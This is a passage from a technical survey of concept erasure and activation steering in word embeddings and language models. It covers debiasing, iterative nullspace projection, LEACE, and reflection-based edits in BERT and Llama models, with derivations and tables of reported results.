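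Pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* go through the other step, equalise. Let $\mu$ be the midpoint of the pair and $\nu = \mu - (\mu\cdot g)\,g$ its neutral part. Each word $w$ of the pair becomes

$$w' = \nu + \sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{(w\cdot g)\,g - (\mu\cdot g)\,g}{\|(w\cdot g)\,g - (\mu\cdot g)\,g\|}.$$

The midpoint's gender component is the average of the two words' components, so one word lies above it by the same amount as the other lies below. The fraction is therefore $g$ for one word and $-g$ for the other. Writing $\rho$ for the square root, the new vectors are

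$$x' = \nu + \rho g, \qquad t' = \nu - \rho g.$$

Because $\nu$ is orthogonal to $g$, reflecting $x'$ across the hyperplane gives $x' - 2\rho g = t'$. In the edited embedding, this one reflection therefore swaps the two words in every equalised pair. Every neutralised word lies on the hyperplane, so the reflection leaves it unchanged and it is equally far from both words in each pair. The edit creates this symmetry from lists of pairs and neutral words chosen in advance, so the symmetry is not evidence about the original vectors.

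Equalising doesn't bring the two words closer together. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance after the edit is

$$\|x'-t'\|^2 = 4\rho^2 = \|x-t\|^2 + 4(\mu\cdot g)^2,$$

which is never less than before. What changes is the direction of the difference, which now lies wholly along $g$.

In word2vec, *male* and *female* both lie on the female side, so rescaling their gender components without first subtracting the midpoint's component would give the two words the same vector.

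The same paper found that a second hyperplane separates words that are gendered by definition from neutral words. A word's position along $g$ shows which gender it is associated with, and its position along the direction perpendicular to the second hyperplane shows whether gender is part of its meaning. A gender mirror uses only the position along $g$, so it can't distinguish a word like *queen* from a stereotyped word equally far from the mirror.

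### What remains after neutralising

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the debiased vectors still contained gender. They removed words that are gendered by definition from the debiased word2vec embedding and ranked the remaining 26,189 by their position along *he* − *she* in the original vectors. They also compared ordinary GloVe with GN-GloVe, an embedding that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had trained to concentrate gender in its last coordinate.

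| Test | word2vec, before | After | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifying 4,000 words after training on 1,000 others | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The clustering received no gender labels. The classifier was a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Random guessing would score about 50% on both tests.

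Neutralised words keep most of their old neighbours. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Before debiasing, the number of male-leaning words among a profession's nearest neighbours correlated at 0.747 with the profession's position along the gender direction. After debiasing, the correlation with that original position was still 0.606. One would expect most neighbours to remain, because the edit removes less than 1% of a typical word's squared length.

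Neutralising weakens some indirect associations. Before neutralising, the five occupations closest to *softball* as opposed to *football* included *receptionist* and *waitress*. Afterwards, they included *infielder* and *major leaguer* instead, although *bookkeeper* was on both lists.

Gonen and Goldberg's percentages describe the most strongly gendered words. Their classification test uses 5,000 words, about a fifth of the vocabulary, taken from its two extremes, with *petite* and *sassy* at one end and *rookie* and *journeyman* at the other. A classifier could sort many of these by topic, for instance by recognising sports vocabulary. Whether that counts as gender information depends on the purpose. It counts for Gonen and Goldberg, who worry about a program that screens job applications and learns to favour men through such words. Someone who wants to exchange *king* and *queen*, however,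 would rather leave *rookie* unchanged.

### Would a curved subspace do better?

Gender might lie along a curved subspace, which would explain why a flat one misses so much. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested this with kernels. A kernel gives the inner products that word vectors would have after a nonlinear map into a larger space, without computing the map. Removing a flat subspace from the larger space amounts to removing a curved one from the original space. They repeated the component analysis of the gender pairs with several kernels, then neutralised every word and trained a classifier like Gonen and Goldberg's.

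| Method of removal | word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| Linear | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| Radial basis function kernel | 71.6% | 75.4% |
| Sigmoid kernel | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| Laplace kernel | 72.0% | 91.4% |

The kernels did no better than the linear method, and the Laplace kernel did much worse in GloVe. Results on measures of stereotyped associations were similar. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption, but they add that some other nonlinear method might work better.

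This is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's result, because Vargas and Cotterell compared linear and nonlinear removal, and neither removed everything. Even after their linear method, a classifier still scored 20 percentage points above chance. Both methods also learn from the same few pairs, such as *he* and *she*. *Rookie* and *petite* are not counterparts, so neither method learns from whatever makes them easy to sort.

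The 70.2% for word2vec is well below Gonen and Goldberg's 88.88%. The two studies prepared the vectors differently, so the gap doesn't show that one version of the method is better.

### Removing one direction after another

Instead of taking the gender direction from a few pairs, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned it from thousands of labelled words. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

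1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Project every vector so that its component along the classifier's weights becomes zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection on GloVe embeddings of 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then removes the directions it uses. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. They conclude that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace.

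That count depends heavily on the method. A classifier's weights are the normal of a hyperplane that separates the groups, but projecting onto that hyperplane need not erase the attribute. In the example with *man* at (1, 3), a least-squares classifier puts all its weight on the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out leaves four points that a second classifier separates perfectly. Projecting again reduces all four words to a single point, so INLP has removed both dimensions. Projecting out (2, 3) alone would have erased gender and kept the royal words apart from the others.

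Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, prove that INLP can remove more directions than necessary when the predictor is a linear regression. For some other objectives, they prove that it finds the best directions. They treat erasure as a game in which one player chooses a projection $P$ that removes $k$ directions and the other chooses the weights $\theta$ of a linear predictor:

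$$\min_\theta \max_P \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\; \theta^\top P x_n\big),$$

where $y_n$ is the label of vector $x_n$ and $\ell$ is the prediction error. The predictor tries to make the error small and the projection tries to make it large. For linear regression, the solution removes the single direction $X^\top y$, where $X$ is the matrix of word vectors. INLP starts with the weights of the best predictor, $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, which usually point elsewhere.

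If the data are centred and the two groups are equally large, $X^\top y$ points from the average of one group to the average of the other. DensRay gives the same direction for polarity. For classification, the game has no such formula, so Ravfogel and colleagues solve a relaxed version by updating the two players in small, alternating steps. Their illustration with GloVe removes only one direction.

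A simpler method projects out the difference between the average embeddings of the two classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that this kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped associations, but most of its effects on the embedding came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

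### Why one direction is enough for a linear classifier

A general result explains why removing the difference between averages works. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that linear predictors can't achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. This holds for every convex loss, including the usual one for logistic regression.

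One half of the proof replaces each vector with the mean of its class. For a convex loss, this cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the class means coincide, the predictor then gives every word the same output, so it does no better than a constant guess.

For the other half, take logistic regression with two classes, and let $p$ be the share of class 1. A predictor with zero weights gives every word the probability $p$. The gradient of its expected loss with respect to the weights is

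$$p(1-p)\,(\mu_0 - \mu_1),$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the class means. If the means differ, the gradient isn't zero, and a small change to the weights lowers the loss.

The theorem concerns loss, not accuracy. Suppose one class has three words at 1 and one at −3, and the other has three at −1 and one at 3. Both means are zero, so logistic regression assigns every word the same probability, yet a cut at zero classifies six of the eight words correctly.

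An affine map makes the means of two classes equal if its matrix sends their difference $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ to zero. That takes a single direction, so the edit has rank one. Many maps qualify, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least on average. With two classes, its formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Every vector slides along $\delta$ until it reaches the hyperplane with normal $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. This is generally an oblique projection. In the four-word example it is exactly the slide along (2, 3) to the vertical line.

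An attribute needs one fewer direction than it has values. LEACE took out 17 directions to remove 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP took out 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. Linear classifiers then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

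The guarantee covers only the vectors used for fitting. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the difference that remains between the means on new vectors grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. With a few dozen word pairs in 300 dimensions, that difference could be considerable.

### What a nonlinear classifier can still find

Two classes can have equal means and still be easy to tell apart. If male words lie at −2 and 2 and female words at −1 and 1, both means are zero, but each word's distance from zero shows its gender. After the 35 rounds of INLP that reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy, a small neural network still predicted gender from the GloVe embeddings with 85.0% accuracy.

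Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every possible classifier from detecting an attribute is intractable without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They also note that methods designed to defeat one kernel, such as the one in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, don't protect well against other kernels.

Successful erasure is also hard to confirm. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) describe a case in which neural networks performed at chance on erased vectors while a support vector machine was about 80% accurate. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The erased vectors had still encoded the attribute, but the networks had failed to learn it.

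Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the whole distributions of male and female words, not just their means. Their method, LEOPARD, does this with an orthogonal projection. It works best when LEACE first removes the difference between the means. They compared it on GloVe with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that rewrite the vectors with a neural network.

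| Method | Accuracy of a neural network at predicting gender | Agreement with human ratings of word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD alone, 75 dimensions kept | 57.3% | 0.45 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 125 dimensions kept | 51.8% | 0.64 |

The last row is close to the 50% expected by chance. The map is an ordinary linear projection, so in one sense the result supports Vargas and Cotterell's view that a flat subspace can capture gender. But this method needed a subspace with 175 of the embedding's 300 dimensions, whereas a single direction suffices for linear classifiers. The subspace must also contain a good deal besides gender, so 175 doesn't measure how many dimensions gender itself occupies.

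Restricting how the vectors may move can limit such damage. *MANCE* (2026) adds a step to existing erasure methods to keep each change within the region where natural vectors lie, which makes the edits more selective.

### Equal averages within each profession

Even a linear classifier can sometimes recover an attribute after LEACE if it is restricted to a subset of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues point out in *Null It Out* that gender may be recoverable from nurses' biographies alone even when it can't be recovered across the full set of biographies.

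He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when two attributes are associated. Suppose a group has equal numbers of men and women, all of them nurses or surgeons, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. Suppose also that nurses average $D$ higher than surgeons along some direction, and that men and women in the same profession have the same average. The average woman is then $0.8D - 0.2D = 0.6D$ higher than the average man. An edit that makes those two averages equal, while keeping a gap of $D$ between the professions within each gender, must introduce a gender difference within each profession, placing women $0.6D$ below men.

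He and colleagues tested this on 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of faces. In all four models they examined, the supposedly erased attribute remained detectable within groups. They propose a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each group, removing up to two directions and letting the overall means differ.

Word embeddings have the same conflict wherever gender is correlated with topic. If sport and fashion words differ in gender balance, an edit can give male-leaning and female-leaning words the same average over the whole vocabulary or within each topic, but it can't do both and still keep the two topics linearly distinguishable.

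### From erasing to exchanging

Moving each vector twice as far as LEACE does turns the projection into an oblique reflection. The reflection reverses the difference between the class means, and if the classes are equally large, it swaps the means exactly. *MidSteer* (2026) pairs the two edits in this way. Erasing an attribute requires its covariance with the edited vectors to be zero, and switching the attribute requires that covariance to have the opposite sign from before.

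Exchanging the average male and female vectors is much easier than exchanging individual words. The map that exchanges the averages may still send *king* far from *queen*, because *king* − *queen* can point in a different direction from the difference between the averages. Doubling worked for every word in the four-word example only because the two pairs had identical difference vectors.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, connect erasing and exchanging without a hyperplane. They train one network, the encoder $e$, to turn a vector $x$ into an erased version, and another, the decoder $d$, to rebuild the original from the erased version and the attribute's value $c$. Training minimises

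$$\|x - d(e(x), c)\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{dependence between } e(x) \text{ and } c),$$

averaged over the data, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise dependence. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the encoder can drop it and keep everything else. Giving the decoder the other value, $c'$, produces a converted vector $d(e(x), c')$.

After erasure, classifiers recovered gender from BERT's vectors for biographies with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, and profession with about 74%. At similar gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when trained with profession labels. Simai and colleagues prove that conversion is exact if reconstruction is perfect, the erased vector is independent of the attribute, the attribute is independent of everything else in the data, and a technical condition holds. Gender is rarely independent of everything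 else in the data, as the example of nurses and surgeons shows, though small violations of this condition did only slight harm in the paper's simulations.

Like a shift, this method works only if someone or a separate classifier supplies the right value for each word. The word *person* would need a third value or an instruction to leave it unchanged.

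## Do the same maps work inside language models?

Reversing vectors along a few directions inside the language model BERT makes it predict plural verbs for singular subjects and vice versa, so an edit similar to reflection does work there. But researchers get the largest effects by pushing vectors well past their mirror images, and most edits in use today set an attribute to a chosen value instead of swapping its two values.

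A language model starts from a table of fixed word vectors, and each layer updates every word's vector using the vectors of the other words in the text. A word's vector after a layer is called a hidden state. BERT-base, which was trained to fill in blanked-out words, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

A hidden state combines information about a word and its sentence, so there is no fixed list of states to search for the nearest one. Researchers instead replace the original state with the edited one, run the remaining layers, and see how the model's predictions change. This test is easier to pass than a nearest-word lookup, because any edited state that leads to the right prediction passes. But an edited state unlike any that the model normally produces can also make it output gibberish.

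The two scores used for word embeddings have close equivalents for language models. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) trains separate classifiers to check edited states. Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the attribute it targets, and selectivity measures how little it changes other attributes. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, just as it has perfect stability.

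### Folding instead of reflecting

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced an edit called AlterRep. They used it to study relative clauses, such as *that the officers love* in "The skater that the officers love is happy". The attribute is whether a word is inside such a clause or outside it. The edit has five steps:

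1. Collect hidden states for words inside relative clauses and words outside them.
2. Run eight rounds of iterative nullspace projection. This gives eight directions $w_1, \dots, w_8$ at right angles to one another, each the normal of a hyperplane that separates the two groups.
3. Split a hidden state $h$ into its components along these directions and a remainder $h^N$.
4. Choose a value. For "inside", flip the sign of every negative component. For "outside", flip the sign of every positive one.
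5. Multiply the eight components by a strength $\alpha$ and add the remainder back.

The two edits can be written as

$$h^{+} = h^N + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{8} |w_i\cdot h|\,w_i, \qquad h^{-} = h^N - \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{8} |w_i\cdot h|\,w_i.$$

At strength 1, each component on the wrong side moves to its mirror image and the others don't change. Ravfogel and colleagues used strength 4 in their main experiments, so components of −0.5 and 0.5 both become 2 instead of 0.5.

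AlterRep therefore isn't an involution. At strength 1, it sends a point and its mirror image to the same place, and repeating the same edit changes nothing. At strength 4, repeating the edit multiplies the components by 4 again. AlterRep also requires someone to choose the target value, which a reflection doesn't. But unlike a shift, it doesn't require knowing which value the state had before.

### Does BERT use the boundary of a clause?

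In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb *is* lies outside the relative clause and agrees with *skater*. If BERT treated the verb as part of the clause, the verb should agree with *officers* instead. Ravfogel and colleagues masked the verb, edited its hidden state in one layer, and compared the probabilities of *is* and *are*. They had learned the eight directions from past-tense sentences to keep information about singular and plural verbs out of the directions.

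Before the edit, BERT-base preferred the right verb in 95% of sentences where the two nouns differed in number, and it gave the wrong verb an average probability of 8%. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised that probability by up to 14 percentage points, in layer 7. Marking it as outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, marking the verb as outside lowered the probability by up to 16 points and corrected up to 30% of the sentences.

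Only edits in layers 5 to 8 changed the predictions as grammar requires. Yet in every layer, a linear classifier could tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them with over 90% accuracy. So a hyperplane can separate an attribute's two values in a layer even if moving a state across it doesn't change the predictions as expected.

Two controls make the result in the middle layers more convincing. Eight random directions produced only small changes that didn't follow the predicted pattern, and the edit had little effect on sentences without relative clauses. However, the edit's strength has to be moderate, because it began to cause errors in these simpler sentences too at a strength of 6, and more so at 8.

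The directions derived from one kind of relative clause also worked on other kinds, including clauses without *that*, though less well. BERT evidently represents some of what these clauses have in common.

### Exchanging singular and plural subjects

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, came closer to a true exchange. They also found directions by iterative nullspace projection, this time for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Their edit is

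$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (b_j\cdot h)\,b_j,$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the directions. At $\alpha = 2$ it reverses every component exactly, which amounts to reflecting across $k$ mirrors at right angles, one after another. Nobody has to supply the subject's number or choose a new one. At that strength the edit is an involution on hidden states.

Hao and Linzen tried strengths of 2, 3 and 5 and focused on 5, which had the largest effect. A strength of 5 multiplies each component by −4, as AlterRep does to components on the wrong side. BERT originally chose the right verb in 91.7% of sentences. After they edited every word's state in layer 8 using eight directions, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6%.

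Editing only the subject's state in that layer left 57.5% of verbs correct. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", *admires* also shows that the author is singular, so BERT can still recover the number after an edit to *author*. When the subject was the only cue, editing its state alone in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero.

In the last three layers, neither version of the edit had any effect at first. Hao and Linzen then learned the directions from the blanked-out verb's states instead of the subject's, and accuracy in layer 12 fell to 7.6%. A failed edit may therefore have targeted the wrong word, which is one reason for caution about AlterRep's weak results outside the middle layers. Another, given by Ravfogel and colleagues, is that BERT's later layers are nonlinear and may transform an edited state in ways a linear method can't account for.

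The edit was also selective. It didn't affect BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, when applied to words other than nouns and verbs. Reversing eight random directions multiplied perplexity by 52.8 on average.

These results look far better than those for plurals in word2vec, where a single mirror exchanged only 4 of 776 test words, but the BERT test is easier. BERT passes if it gives *are* a higher probability than *is*, so moving a state to the other side of a boundary may be enough. In the word2vec test, the reflected vector had to be closer to one particular word than to any other in the vocabulary. Hao and Linzen also reversed up to eight directions, rather than the single direction a mirror reverses.

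### Adding a vector

The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the shift is still the most popular edit. In the usual method, called activation steering, researchers average the hidden states for texts with an attribute, subtract the average for texts without it, and add a multiple of this difference to each state while the model runs.

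The arithmetic of a model's last step shows what a shift does to predictions. Leaving aside some details of normalisation, the model multiplies the final state $h$ by an output vector $\gamma_y$ for each word $y$, and the word's probability is proportional to $e^{h\cdot\gamma_y}$. The log-odds of two words are therefore

$$\log\frac{P(\textit{is})}{P(\textit{are})} = h\cdot(\gamma_{is} - \gamma_{are}).$$

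Adding a fixed vector changes this number by the same amount for every sentence. Suppose the shift divides the odds of *is* by 81. Odds of 9 to 1 for *is* then become 9 to 1 for *are*, as intended. But odds of 99 to 1 for *is* become 99 to 81, which still favours *is*, and odds that were already 9 to 1 for *are* become 729 to 1.

Reflecting $h$ across the hyperplane through the origin with normal $\gamma_{is} - \gamma_{are}$ reverses the sign of the log-odds instead. Odds of 9 to 1 become 1 to 9, odds of 99 to 1 become 1 to 99, and reflecting again restores the original odds. In the final layer, any two words with different output vectors therefore have a reflection that exactly swaps their odds. The reflection for *is* and *are* also works for *has* and *have* only if the difference between the output vectors of *has* and *have* is parallel to the difference for *is* and *are*.

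The linear representation hypothesis proposes that language models represent each concept with one direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) summarises a formal version by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch. Under certain conditions on the model's odds, all the directions that make a concept more probable are parallel, and the difference of means points the same way.

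Bigelow and colleagues then tested whether a shift changes the log-odds by an amount that depends on its size but not on the prompt. They asked Llama 3.1 yes-or-no questions about its personality, varying the size of the shift and the number of example answers in the prompt. A model built on this assumption predicted the probabilities for shift sizes it hadn't been fitted to, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. This is good evidence that shifts have predictable effects, but the experiment didn't test whether one map could exchange two answers.

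### Matching the spread as well as the average

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives the shift as the affine map that gives male states the same average as female states while moving them as little as possible, measured by squared distance. This map adds the difference of means to the male states and leaves the female states unchanged.

This principle favours a shift over a reflection. Suppose male states average $\mu$ along some direction and female states average $-\mu$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$. Shifting every male state by $-2\mu$ gives a mean squared movement of $4\mu^2$. Reflecting across zero also produces the right average and spread, but it moves each state $x$ by $-2x$, so the mean squared movement is $4\mu^2 + 4\sigma^2$. But the reflection needs no labels. For the shift, Singh and colleagues had to train a small neural network to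 pick out the male states, and it was right 96.8% of the time.

A shift can't correct a difference in spread. If the two groups have standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ and averages $\mu$ and $\mu'$, the one-dimensional version of Singh and colleagues' second map is

$$f(x) = \mu' + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}(x-\mu).$$

If male states average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and female states average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the affine map sends a male state at 4 to −1. A mirror at 0 would send it to −4. The affine map preserves the order of the states, which the mirror reverses. In many dimensions, matrices replace the standard deviations and the map matches the covariances.

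Singh and colleagues tested both maps on short biographies. They moved all the male biographies' states to the female side and trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between how often the classifier recognised men's professions and how often it recognised women's.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 |
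| LEACE | 13.7 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Match averages | 14.1 | 9.4 | 13.9 |
| Match averages and covariances | 9.3 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

Matching covariances reduced the gap most in all three models and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. It also broke up the clustering by gender that Gonen and Goldberg had found in word embeddings even after debiasing. About 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, as expected by chance. But the experiment measures only how well the two groups merge, so it doesn't show whether each man's biography is mapped to where the same biography of a woman would be.

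In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) aim to find a counterpart for each individual state. They keep the part of the state that carries no linear information about gender and use regression to predict the other part from it. They fit the regression for "female" only on texts about women, so it estimates the gender component that an otherwise similar text about a woman would have. The method also works for attributes with more than two values.

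The map assumes that the two parts are linearly related, and the argument that its results are true counterfactuals also assumes normal distributions. It isn't an involution, because it discards the original gender component. Converting a state from male to female and back gives the predicted male state, which lacks whatever was unusual about the original.

### Keeping a state's length

A shift usually changes the length of a state as well as its direction. Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, object to this because they found that the states within a layer have roughly the same length. Their alternative starts from a reflection, which preserves length. (*Householder* is the name for the matrix $I - 2uu^\top$.)

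One method trains a linear classifier, with its hyperplane passing through the origin, to separate states for true answers from states for false ones. It reflects each state on the false side across the hyperplane to get a mirror image. A small network then predicts an angle, and the method rotates the original state by that angle towards its mirror image, or past it. States on the true side stay as they are. The method assumes that the desired state lies in the plane containing the original and its mirror image.

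Pham and Nguyen tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false answers, training on just under half of them and testing on the other half. These are the percentages of questions for which the model gave the true answer the highest probability:

| Edit | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 36.4 | 54.3 |
| Added vector | 33.7 | 39.9 | not tested |
| Reflection alone | 30.1 | 35.9 | 53.8 |
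| Reflection and predicted angle | 51.8 | 52.3 | 55.0 |

The standard errors are about 2 to 2.5 points, so reflection alone made no detectable difference. This is probably because reflection barely turns a vector that lies close to the mirror, which is also why almost any mirror was stable in word2vec. The predicted angle isn't limited in this way. The large gains in the two Llama models therefore support a rotation whose size depends on the state, but they are not evidence that the rotation should end at the mirror image.

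The full method hardly affected fluency. Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 13.7, while adding a vector raised it to 14.2 at the recommended strength and to 134 at just over three times that strength. The comparison slightly favors the rotation, because the rotation skips states that the classifier already places on the true side, while the added vector changes every state.

*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates states instead of reflecting them, within a fixed plane that contains the attribute's direction. It turns the part of each state that lies in the plane to a chosen angle, keeping its length, and leaves the other dimensions unchanged. Like AlterRep, it forces a value, because states that pointed in different directions within the plane now point the same way there. A reflection would give each state a new angle that depends on its original one.

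This uniformity may be a weakness. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested the rotation on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the truth, and found an average improvement of only 2.2 percentage points. It attributes the poor result to the fixed angle, which ignores the content of the input. The test edited a single layer, although *Selective Steering* (2026) had already adapted the method to select which layers to edit.

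### Is it the direction or the length that matters?

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) compared edits that reach the same direction but differ in length. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all released in 2024, and tested truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

First they trained linear classifiers on the hidden states. Scaling every state to length 1 barely affected accuracy, while classifiers given only the lengths did little better than guessing. Length by itself therefore carries almost no information about these attributes, but the following arithmetic suggests that it still matters for editing.

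Suppose an edit should raise the cosine between a state and the attribute's direction from 0 to 0.7. If the state's length must stay the same, the part of the state orthogonal to that direction has to be multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - 0.7^2} \approx 0.71$. Adding a multiple of the direction leaves that part unchanged but makes the state about 1.4 times as long.

At this strength, the length-preserving edit damaged fluency and general knowledge much more than the matching addition did. Lengthening the edited vectors by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity by no more than about 2.5 points. Aparin and Gaintseva tried no larger increase, and this one gave the lowest perplexity every time, so the best length may be even greater.

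Length was only part of the explanation. Restoring the original lengths after adding one fixed vector to every state made little difference. Two length-preserving edits with the same average cosine also behaved differently, depending on how they spread the change across words.

An exact reflection avoids the trade-off because it preserves both the length of the state and everything outside the attribute's direction. But it can only turn a cosine of $c$ with that direction into $-c$, so a state at −0.1 ends up at 0.1. Moving it to 0.7 would require an edit that isn't an exact reflection. This helps explain why AlterRep and the edit by Hao and Linzen both multiply the reversed components by 4.

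### When an exchange is the wrong goal

The clearest example of an exact reflection exchanging two concepts comes from an image generator. *MidSteer* reflected SDXL's hidden states along the direction from "horse" to "motorcycle", which affected both requests for horses and requests for motorcycles. The scores measure how well the images matched each word.

| Request | Edit | Match with *horse* | Match with *motorcycle* |
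|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | None | 71.0 | 49.1 |
| Horse | Reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 |
| Motorcycle | None | 51.8 | 70.7 |
| Motorcycle | Reflection | 68.3 | 52.9 |

Horses became motorcycles and motorcycles became horses, as attribute transfer requires. *MidSteer* counts the second change as a failure because it aims to replace horses and leave motorcycles alone. Its own affine map does this, and when motorcycles are requested, the output's match with the word "motorcycle" stays at 70.7.

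One-way edits suit most practical uses of steering. Someone who wants a model to be more truthful doesn't want its true answers to become false. *MidSteer* tested the switch from toxicity to helpfulness in Llama 2. The reflection-type edit barely changed the toxicity score, from 0.37 to 0.38, while the one-way map lowered it to 0.28. Both edits were applied at several times the strength of a plain switch or well past the exact mirror, so these results don't test an exchange.

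### Do models give each attribute one direction?

The success of linear classifiers and shifts supports the linear representation hypothesis, but less strongly than it appears to, because both can work even if an attribute also affects the state in other ways. A linear classifier requires only a hyperplane with most states on the correct sides, and a shift requires only a direction that changes the odds.

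Canby and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear edits in BERT, using singular and plural subjects. The nonlinear edits adjusted a state in small steps until a neural network classified it as plural instead of singular, or the reverse. These edits were more reliable than the linear method AlterRep in the early and middle layers, but linear edits were more reliable in the later layers. No method was reliable in every layer. Canby and colleagues warn that evidence of linear representations from a model's first or last layers may not apply to the layers between.

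Hao and Linzen's near-zero accuracy in the early layers seems to contradict this, but they edited the subject's state, whereas Canby and colleagues edited the blanked-out verb's state, which probably contains little information about the subject in early layers. Number could be encoded linearly in one word's states but not in another's.

Canby and colleagues found that setting an attribute to a new value was more reliable than erasing it in every layer of BERT. They also found that the more reliable edits had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. Poor results from erasing an attribute therefore don't show that exchanging its values will fail.

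Two of these studies used eight directions, but the attributes may have fewer than eight dimensions, because iterative nullspace projection can find more directions than an attribute occupies. Hao and Linzen's edit had a stronger effect when it used more directions, which could mean that grammatical number occupies several dimensions or that the extra directions carried related information.

Karkada and colleagues showed that the months of the year lie on a closed loop. The months are a clearer counterexample because a loop takes at least two dimensions. If the 12 months are evenly spaced around a circle, moving each one forward by six is an involution that swaps June with December and March with September. A mirror through March and September also swaps June with December, but it leaves March and September where they are and sends May to January instead of November. Only a half-turn, which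 reverses two directions at once, gets all six pairs right.
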